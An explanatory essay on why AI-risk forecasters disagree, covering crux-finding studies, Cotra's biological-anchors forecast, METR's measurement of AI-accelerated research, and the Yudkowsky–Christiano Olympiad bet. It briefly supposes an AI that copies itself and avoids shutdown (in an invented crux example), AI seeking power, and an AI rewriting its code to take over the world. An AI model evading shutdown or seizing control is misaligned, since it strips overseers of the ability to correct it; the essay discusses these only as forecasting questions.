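Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had been trying to resolve such disagreements for years. He later estimated how long he had spent with the people whose views were furthest from MIRI's: about 100 hours with Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. The last four were from Open Philanthropy. He warned that these were very rough guesses and that the figure for Christiano could be anywhere from 50 to 200 hours.

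He had tried ordinary argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none of them noticeably helped. He concluded that the differences were "deep and fractal", meaning that each disagreement contains more disagreements of the same kind. He thought established researchers already agreed about most things that could be tested easily. He still recommended writing arguments down, because they can persuade bystanders even when they have no effect on the person addressed.

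If Soares is right, a list of cruxes for this dispute would either be very long or stop at an arbitrary level of detail. But his evidence is weaker than it looks, because the five estimates add up to 205 hours, about five full working weeks spread over years. One reader was surprised that people had spent so little concentrated time on what they considered the most important topic in the world. Another replied that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had put in hours of their own, and that spending a thousand hours trying to agree with one person would take a good part of a year away from research.

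Two people in the same discussion inadvertently showed how hard cruxes are to pin down. Both were worried about AI and broadly on the same side, but they could not agree on which claim their side depended on. One claimed that MIRI would throw a party and close down if someone produced a good enough refutation of the belief that advanced AI won't have human-friendly values by default. The other didn't believe it, because even if very advanced AIs reliably turned out friendly, weaker ones might kill everybody first.

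*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* is a little more hopeful. It compares resolving a deep disagreement to learning a martial art, which films compress into a short musical montage. Two people may need only 30 hours to explain themselves, but they rarely find more than four at a time, and a new idea can take a year to sink in. Its evidence that progress is possible includes Christiano's work on takeoff, which helped some people stop talking past each other even though the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky never really ended.

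One reader blamed the procedure, writing that if people debate something for a month without progress, either their method is broken or someone isn't trying. He suggested that each side separately list its claims in order of importance and sort the evidence for each by whether it is verifiable by outsiders, circumstantial, based on personal experience or only intuition. Another reader thought people lacked any incentive to agree. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, a well-designed process with paid participants should do better than Soares did.

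### Maps and models

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main hypotheses in AI alignment, with arrows showing how they bear on one another. One hypothesis is that advanced AI will be a single agent pursuing goals, though some researchers expect a collection of separate services instead. Another is that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. Cottier and Shah left out claims that nearly everyone in the field accepted, and said they had not tried to include every argument.

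A map like this solves the bundling problem, because readers can accept one box and reject the next without wondering which camp that puts them in. But the arrows don't show how strong the connections are, and a newcomer to the field can't tell which boxes people disagree about. Shah himself took part in the MIRI conversations two years later, and the participants still had to look for where they disagreed.

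*Why They Disagree* applies a similar method to guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It breaks the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals, and traces their differences over existential risk mainly to causal premises. This is useful because it means people who disagree about the danger mostly don't have different values. But the finding is too general to be much help to a reader who wants to know whether takeoff will be fast.

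Davidson's 2023 model quantifies the relationships that the arrows represent. It treats AI progress as growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. Takeoff starts when AI could do 20% of the intellectual tasks that people are paid for and ends when it could do all of them. If AI that could do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20%, and effective compute grows tenfold each year, takeoff lasts four years, or less if AI speeds up the research. If the gap is only a factor of ten, takeoff lasts at most a year.

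Davidson's best guess was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one. His model is real progress because it lets us ask someone who says "I agree with Yudkowsky about takeoff" how wide the gap is and how much AI helps to close it. But Yudkowsky would probably object to the question, because he expected the decisive step to come from a discovery that wouldn't register as an increase in the same quantity. People can restate their disagreement as different parameter values only if they accept the model.

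### A study designed to find cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the kind of organised process that Soares's critics wanted. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it had found large disagreements about AI between experts and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people from both sides for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

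In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Participants each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, so the most committed gave it about as much time as Soares gave Christiano. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100.

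To judge a possible crux, you need to know how likely each person thinks the event is, and what they would believe about the catastrophe if the event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's public code package for the study, *adversarial-collab*, describes a data file that holds these conditional forecasts for every participant. In an invented example of a very good crux, Ann gives catastrophe a 20% chance and Bob gives it 1%, and they ask whether testers will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

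| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe, if "yes" | Catastrophe, if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 22% | 2% |
| Bob | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap between them | | 16.5 points | 1.5 points |

The gap starts at 19 points and shrinks whatever the testers find. This is possible only because Ann and Bob expect different answers. If both thought "yes" equally likely and one answer brought them closer, the other would have to drive them further apart, and the gap could not shrink on average. So a crux can help settle an argument only if the two sides make different predictions about it, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had a lot of trouble finding one that met this condition.

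The participants had trouble too. One of their best cruxes was much like Ann and Bob's question, and it named METR, then called ARC Evals, as a group that might do the testing. They expected the answer to narrow their gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point. That would leave about 95% of the disagreement in 2030, even if everyone updated as they said they would.

Neither group's views moved much towards the other's during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the reason, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants would learn most from news about alignment research, and the sceptics from real demonstrations of AI seeking power or from the development of lethal technologies. Rosenberg (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk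 debates*, whose subtitle, "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", seems fair.

The study did find one large area of agreement that the headline figures did not show. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked this out as the idea of the week. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go very badly but that it would take a long time, a view that the label "sceptics" hides about as much as a surname would.

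The study had only 22 participants, none chosen to represent Christiano or Yudkowsky, so it doesn't show how many cruxes those two share. But it is fairly strong evidence against the idea that careful people who drop the labels and discuss specific claims will soon find the few that matter.

### Biological anchors, parameter by parameter

Cotra's forecast is the best case for the critics, because it included numbers from the start. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when anyone would be able to afford it. Alexander explains one of her estimates in his 2022 account for Astral Codex Ten. If a model ran on about as much computation as a brain, it might have 10¹⁵ parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations multiplied by its "horizon", roughly the number of seconds between an action and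 feedback on whether it was a good idea. With a horizon of one day, this comes to almost 10³⁵ operations, about twelve orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ or so that GPT-3 had needed.

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the dispute he had once called "Yudkowsky contra Cotra" and asked which inputs had been wrong. He relied on a report card by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI.

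| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

They were close on what companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they ignored that companies would train each model for longer. Their biggest mistake was about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% they had predicted. That mistake accounts for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

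At a steady growth rate of 3.6 times a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years. At 10.7 times a year it takes less than 12, which would move the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a date in the 2050s, but the effect is similar. Putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, as Crox did, changed its date from 2043 to 2030.

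Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general intelligence. Even the original rate is only about a 1.7-fold improvement in efficiency per year. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

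The report's famous oddities turned out not to matter much. One of the anchors was the computation done by all the animals in evolutionary history, nearly all of it by nematode worms. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and Astral Codex Ten says that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. Readers who followed the dispute as a contest over whether biological anchors were silly were therefore watching the wrong part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer, arguing that the whole structure depended on one or two numbers, but he saw Moore's Law as the main problem and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and complained that she had used single values instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a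 10% chance to dates as early as the ones most forecasters now consider likely.

This is much better than another contest between Yudkowsky and Cotra. A reader learns what went wrong, why an intelligent person got it wrong, and which number to watch next time. It was possible because Cotra had published her parameters and Alexander could wait for the data.

Even so, it did not end the original argument, because Yudkowsky had objected to the method itself. Alexander answers that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict had appeared by early 2026. He still thinks Yudkowsky's conclusion was right, because Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either through a new paradigm or because deep learning paid off early. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that this is too easy on Cotra, and says that the crux is which methods produce arguments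 connected to reality. If you multiply five guesses together, each wrong by a factor of about two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four to five. If one of the guesses has nothing to do with the world, the others can't correct for it. On this view, the nematodes were a reason to doubt the whole report, even if removing them changes nothing.

The essay also argues that "test-time compute", which means letting a model think longer before it answers, was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander calls test-time compute a kink too small to explain the error. Whether it counts as a new paradigm depends on what Yudkowsky meant by the term, so the discussion has to return to a named person's views. The essay also declares Yudkowsky the winner, in a section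 called "The Final Score".

One of Alexander's readers doubted that the wrong parameter was the real cause. He suggested that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little room to do this, because hers was the only study of its kind available and nearly everything else in the model was right. The reader pointed out that she did have other things to adjust, since she made about five changes when she later shortened her forecast, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The reader admitted that his suspicion is hard to test. But someone deciding how far to trust the next forecast might reasonably want to know who paid for it and what answer they expected, and a table of parameters doesn't include that.

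### AI research at twice the speed

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which is the part of the takeoff dispute that Yudkowsky cared about most. By late 2026, researchers could measure whether development was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its researchers.

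The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, which was mainly assisting researchers and not yet working alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put AI's share at about 80%, with high uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

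Christiano said that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before one that is great at it. An assistant that doubles the speed of research is a good example of the first kind. Yudkowsky never needed to deny that such a stage might exist, only that it would last long enough to be useful. We can't tell from the doubling how long the stage will last. If research stays at twice the old speed, what used to be ten years of progress takes five. If the speed instead doubles again after each of those ten years' worth of progress, the first takes six months, the second takes three, and all ten take less than one year.

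Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. The crux is whether the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this question into three steps. A better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a better AI. This loop can speed up by itself, even with a fixed supply of chips, but only if the three steps together are strong enough.

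Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe. He has changed his mind less about the second. Research has doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument he had heard from economists, but he had always found it more plausible that the shortage would come later. On the third step, he replies to people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up that, if it didn't, improving AI must have become easier than anyone thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. Overall, he moved a lot towards expecting full automation soon and only moderately towards expecting an explosion after it.

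Davidson's three steps are probably the closest anyone has come to the impersonal account that the critics want. People can update on each step separately, and none of the steps is tied to a person's name. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment. For now, an outsider's view of whether the loop is strong enough still depends on trusting a named organization, METR.

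Other evidence points the opposite way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which was about well-specified tasks at a different company. But it makes a compounding explosion within a year look less likely, because real research is full of badly specified tasks. The two men still disagree about whether AI will master those tasks gradually or all at once, and the data doesn't settle it.

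Christiano's own test of takeoff may not help much either. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output is growing at about 3% a year, so no four-year doubling is under way, and one that began in late 2026 could not finish before late 2030. If AI research kept compounding and output doubled within a single year before then, takeoff would be fast by his definition, even though AI had first gone through the mediocre stage he predicted.

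## The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano have scored themselves against each other on only one public prediction, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The contest lasts two days, and contestants get four and a half hours each day to solve three problems. The six problems are worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold.

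### 8% against 16%

Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged their estimates in November 2021. Christiano had competed at the Olympiad in 2008 and at first thought an AI had almost no chance of a gold by 2025. He then looked through ten years of past papers and found them easier for a machine than he remembered, partly because four correct solutions had sometimes been enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky had heard that forecasters on Metaculus also gave about 8%, and answered that his own estimate was at least 16%.

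*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms in February. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard within the time limits in any one of the years from 2022 to 2025. The stake was what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning how seriously other people should take the two men's views.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. To avoid choosing the hardest problem after seeing the paper, he defined it in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be problem 3. He thought programs could solve most geometry problems by brute force, while hard combinatorics problems each needed a new idea. A gold medal was a noisier test, because an AI could get lucky with an easy paper.

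Both men expected to see no gold. Yudkowsky gave that outcome 84%, so it would be misleading to say that he predicted the medal.

### What a bit is worth

To score a bet like this, you compare the probabilities that the two people gave to whatever actually happened.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.095 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

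Each bit of credit doubles the weight you give one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky gets log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if there is a gold, and Christiano gets log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, if there isn't. If you began by trusting them equally, you would give Yudkowsky two thirds of the total weight after a gold. After four years without one, you would give Christiano about 52% and Yudkowsky 48%.

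Christiano would need almost eight wins of this size to make up for one loss, which is fair because he expected to win much more often than lose. By their own probabilities, Christiano could expect to gain an average of 0.04 bits from the bet and Yudkowsky 0.05. So both men had good reason to think observers would learn very little from it.

The stakes depend on the two forecasts themselves, not just the gap between them. If Christiano had said one third and Yudkowsky two thirds, Yudkowsky would still have earned one bit if an AI won gold, but Christiano would have earned a whole bit if none did. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if an AI won, and invited him to name a higher probability in advance, which would also have meant losing more if no AI won. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

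Christiano originally wrote that if observers had given the two men equal weight, they should give Yudkowsky twice as much if an AI won gold. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man seemed to have worked very hard on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano mostly agreed, saying that people already had other evidence about both men and that it wasn't independent of this bet. He also said the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while observers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the advice to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much in either direction.

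The bit is still a correct score for the two forecasts, but it doesn't mean you should trust one forecaster twice as much about everything else.

### What a gold would mean

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his own mind, which was probably more useful than the score. He would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also raise his estimate for a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on steadily making models bigger. And he would admit that the future was harder to predict than he had thought.

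If Christiano gave a gold an 8% chance overall and thought it would raise the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, he must have given a gold about a 13% chance in worlds heading for a hard takeoff and about 6% in the others. Somebody who shared all his other views but was certain of a hard takeoff would therefore have said about 13%, not far from Yudkowsky's 16%. These were rough guesses, but they connect the bet to the larger dispute more closely than its subject would suggest.

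Christiano then said a gold would provide little evidence about deep facts concerning intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He said it wouldn't test whether trends can be extrapolated, since theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. It also wouldn't test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields, or his expectation of heavy investment in economically important ones, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value. He said other questions were relevant to these issues, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one they disagreed about.

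He added that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction, but somewhat less. A silver or bronze would not change his mind, since he gave that about a 20% chance.

### Two Olympiads

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. They took two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into formal language.

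By then, people were betting play money on the outcome in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market would resolve to "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. But Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. In early 2025, traders argued about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, as long as it had never seen them. Christiano replied that he would now judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

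Shortly before that contest, he published much more detailed conditions. He would give no partial credit and would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report only the one that won. He said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed until the end of the year to try the 2025 problems. Traders put the chance of a gold at 45% around this time.

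OpenAI announced on 19 July, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison, that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model. The Google DeepMind model was given the problems in ordinary language and finished within the time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. Both systems solved all but the sixth problem, which was just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved to "yes".

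Christiano's 4% prediction held up. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so under his rule it was the hardest, and neither system solved it. The rule had also mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but failed problem 3. Problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so we can't compare their forecasts on it. Christiano doesn't deserve much credit for an outcome he had considered 96% likely, but he had correctly identified the kind of problem that would be hardest for machines.

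This weakness did not last long. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, earned a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad. Huawei's model did too, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, while only seven of the 666 human contestants did. An investor gave the same problems to four other models and said that they all scored the full 42 points. These results don't count towards the bet, which ended in 2025, but if it had run for one more year, Christiano would have lost on the hardest problem as well.

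### How much did the medal teach?

According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the medal revealed little about AI progress because the exam was unusually lopsided. The American team's coach gave difficulty ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the systems solved, and 50 to the sixth. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had included at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had been rated 50.

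AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest by May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So the 2025 exam could only show that AI was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", which people already knew. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they wrote five long proofs without a logical gap. But on the first problem they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that a person can see from a picture and explain in a sentence.

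This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet started in early 2022, and most of the surprising progress came between then and the medal, which confirmed it. Someone who had followed every new model should have been changing their mind for years and had little reason to do so on the day of the announcement, while someone who had read Christiano's forecast in 2022 and then ignored AI should have made the whole update at once.

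Christiano explained his low number a few days before the contest, when he still didn't know whether he had lost. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how difficult tasks in his own field were. Yudkowsky had also chosen the subject on which they differed most, which made it more likely that one of them was mistaken about it. Christiano pointed out that he had revised his early estimates within a week without seeing any progress in AI, so that part of the error had little to do with forecasting AI. He suspected that wanting to be consistent had then kept his final number too low.

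But Christiano didn't blame the whole error on this. He thought the main reason was that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mostly worried that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, language models won gold by writing ordinary proofs, in a year when it took 35 points. So the bet revealed a real error about AI, along with a few that only concerned his memory of the Olympiad.

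### The score and the question

About two months after Christiano published the terms, Alexander wrote in his takeoff post on Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky thought it "a little bit more likely" than Christiano did that an AI would win the Olympiad "before 2025". The deadline is wrong. A reader who took it literally would have settled the bet in Christiano's favor after the 2024 silver, seven months before he lost. Alexander also left out that Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's and that both men thought a gold was unlikely.

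Alexander admitted that he had not followed all the comments needed to see how the bet connected to the rest of the debate. His advice, if an AI won, was to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess". As advice about whom to trust, this was better than Christiano's original suggestion of doubling Yudkowsky's weight, and close to what Christiano ended up recommending. But Alexander's post was about takeoff speeds, and Christiano had written that a gold might raise his own estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. Including that estimate would have helped readers more than naming a person to update towards, because it connected the bet to the subject of the post.

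Defenders of naming people can point out that people followed this prediction for more than three years. Forecasts rarely get this much attention unless someone well known makes them. When a trader on Manifold asked Yudkowsky in 2025 whether he would rule on difficult cases, he answered that it had been a "fairly noticeable debate", so he expected that he and Christiano would work out how it had been settled. Christiano wrote out detailed conditions because people were waiting for his verdict. He had also committed publicly to what a gold medal would mean, which made the result hard to explain away afterwards.

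People who attended only to Yudkowsky and Christiano missed a better forecast in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. A reader put the chance of a gold at 30% and, when asked why, said he just had an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, he beat Yudkowsky by log₂(30/16), or about 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter sided with Yudkowsky but thought their reasons differed, and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance even higher than 16%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion.

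He was right to be uneasy. If many people who rejected Yudkowsky's theory would have given the same number or a higher one, the gold medal is evidence against Christiano's estimate but only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory. This is easy to overlook in a contest between two people, because evidence against one man's view seems to support the other's.

When the result came in, a commenter called it pretty close to "EY wins", using Yudkowsky's initials. Another reader wrote that by this point they had lost track of the models that had produced the disagreement, and had even forgotten why people confused timelines with takeoff speed. Such a reader can't learn from "Yudkowsky won" which of Christiano's two forecasts to reconsider. Christiano had answered that question in 2022, giving a number for each forecast, in the post the reader was commenting on.

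## What readers take from a named contest

Critics expect readers of a named contest to remember who was winning, while Alexander's defenders expect them to remember the arguments, because each one comes with a name. The commenter who had lost track of the models is evidence against the defenders, but one reader proves little. A few people who followed the takeoff debate left some record of what they learned from it. Researchers have also run experiments on political news that treats elections as contests, though the participants read about politicians rather than AI.

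### A poll of 35 readers

When Alexander declared a winner in Astral Codex Ten, he relied partly on a survey run by Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, in which 35 people gave their positions before and after reading. The median moved two points towards Yudkowsky on a nine-point scale, but the mean rose by less than one point, from 5.2 to 6.06. A median can move two points when a few people near the middle change their answers.

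Harth put the survey in the comments under the raw log of the 2021 debate, before Alexander had written his post, so at best it measured the effect of the log. Respondents probably gave their earlier opinions from memory. They had also read a long transcript, the third in a series, and then gone through the comments, which makes them unusually committed readers.

Even for the log, the shift is hard to interpret, because readers may have moved towards whoever argued more. One commenter had expected them to move slightly towards Christiano, if they moved at all. Another asked why they would, since Yudkowsky had made lots of arguments and Christiano had made almost none, instead describing his beliefs in order to find a bet.

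A third commenter was not surprised, because people predictably move towards the thesis of any book they read. They shouldn't, because if you already know that a good book will raise your confidence in its thesis from 50% to 60%, you should be at 60% before you open it. By this standard, someone who liked Yudkowsky's arguments but had expected better ones should have moved away from his view. One commenter thought this described him.

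The comments are more informative than the numbers, and critics could quote three of them. One respondent had not changed their view at all because they could not state Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. Another distrusted Yudkowsky because he seemed to avoid bets, which they thought a confident and correct person would not do. A third found Yudkowsky angry and uncharitable, but added that they were "much more on Team Yud than Team Paul".

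But other readers had clearly followed the argument. One now understood that Yudkowsky talks so much about surprise because people can draw a trend line through an advance afterwards, but rarely do it beforehand and often get it wrong when they try. Another numbered the eight examples Yudkowsky had used, from chimpanzees to GPT-3, and noted that Christiano had explicitly challenged three of them (AlphaGo, the Transformer and Google's TPU chips). That reader used the names as defenders hope people will, to remember who had claimed what and which claims had been answered.

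Alexander also cited the Metaculus forecast, which had fallen about four points to 69% for Christiano's version of takeoff. That lowers the odds from roughly 2.7 to 1 to 2.2 to 1, which is the right response to evidence only 1.2 times as likely under Yudkowsky's view as under Christiano's. The debate may not have caused even that change, since forecasters follow other news too. By spring 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was 57%, with 221 people taking part. It had fallen another 12 points in three years, or about one point a quarter. The four-point fall within a few months of the debate was faster, but forecasts don't drift evenly.

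### A reader who carried on

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, whose writer had found Alexander's post so clear, summarises another of the debates for a competition at Berkeley. It calls the two sides "gradualists" and "catastrophists", gives a surname as an example of each, and arranges the material by subject: historical inventions, start-up companies and differences in ability between people.

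Under inventions, he reports that AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends and found ten events that caused large, well-documented jumps, each worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so we can't infer from these ten how common jumps are. A commenter on the original debate estimated that frequency at 24%, and Shah argued that the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. This is one of the most useful passages in the summary, and it hardly mentions Christiano and Yudkowsky.

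The writer also noticed that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance, nearly the same figure Alexander had left in brackets. He remembered this figure even though the debate was framed around named people. He jokes about the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse", but he allows that we may live in neither.

His own readers then discussed how self-improvement works. One argued that an AI that helps with research need not cause an intelligence explosion. If it makes research 10% better, this reader wrote, intelligence goes from 10 to 11, then to 11.1 and 11.11, and never gets much further. Another pointed out that a 10% gain each time gives 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31, which grows without limit. The first reader agreed and said he had been thinking of a series in which the steps shrink. This correction brought them to a large part of what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about, which is whether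 the steps shrink.

This case shows that a named contest can lead someone to the arguments, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Few people enter competitions for summarising debates, and a reader who came away with only the score would have had no reason to write anything.

### Whether to believe Yudkowsky's number

Readers who can't judge an argument may adopt the conclusion of somebody they trust. This deference is often sensible, but in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people deferred too much to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity". Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's fear without weighing his reasons.

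Garfinkel based his case on Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would need very little computing power, rewrite its own code and soon take over the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and recent AI has needed enormous amounts of both. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views too confidently, and that his estimate of the risk deserves no more weight than any other clever person's who has thought about it for a long time.

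Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. One candidate for correction is his statement that Yudkowsky thought economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. According to Garfinkel's footnote, Hanson proposed that number, and Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right except for the very last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology.

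Ngo replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but said he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that originality and calibration are separate. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The first person to take an unpopular theory seriously may deserve great credit without being the best judge of whether it is true.

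Ngo thought the exact probabilities rarely affect what people should do. Shah disagreed, and gave the example of a funder deciding whether to move money from pandemic prevention to AI safety. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic achieves little. The pandemic work keeps 95% of its value if the chance of doom from AI is 5%, but only 5% if the chance is 95%, which was Ngo's guess at Yudkowsky's real estimate.

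Ngo answered that people should defer to whole worldviews rather than single numbers. They would work out what each worldview recommends, then follow each one on the questions most important to it. For example, Yudkowsky's worldview might influence what promising new researchers read, but not how pandemic money is spent. Shah pointed out that money and time are limited, so it still matters whether a worldview gets 10% of them or 20%.

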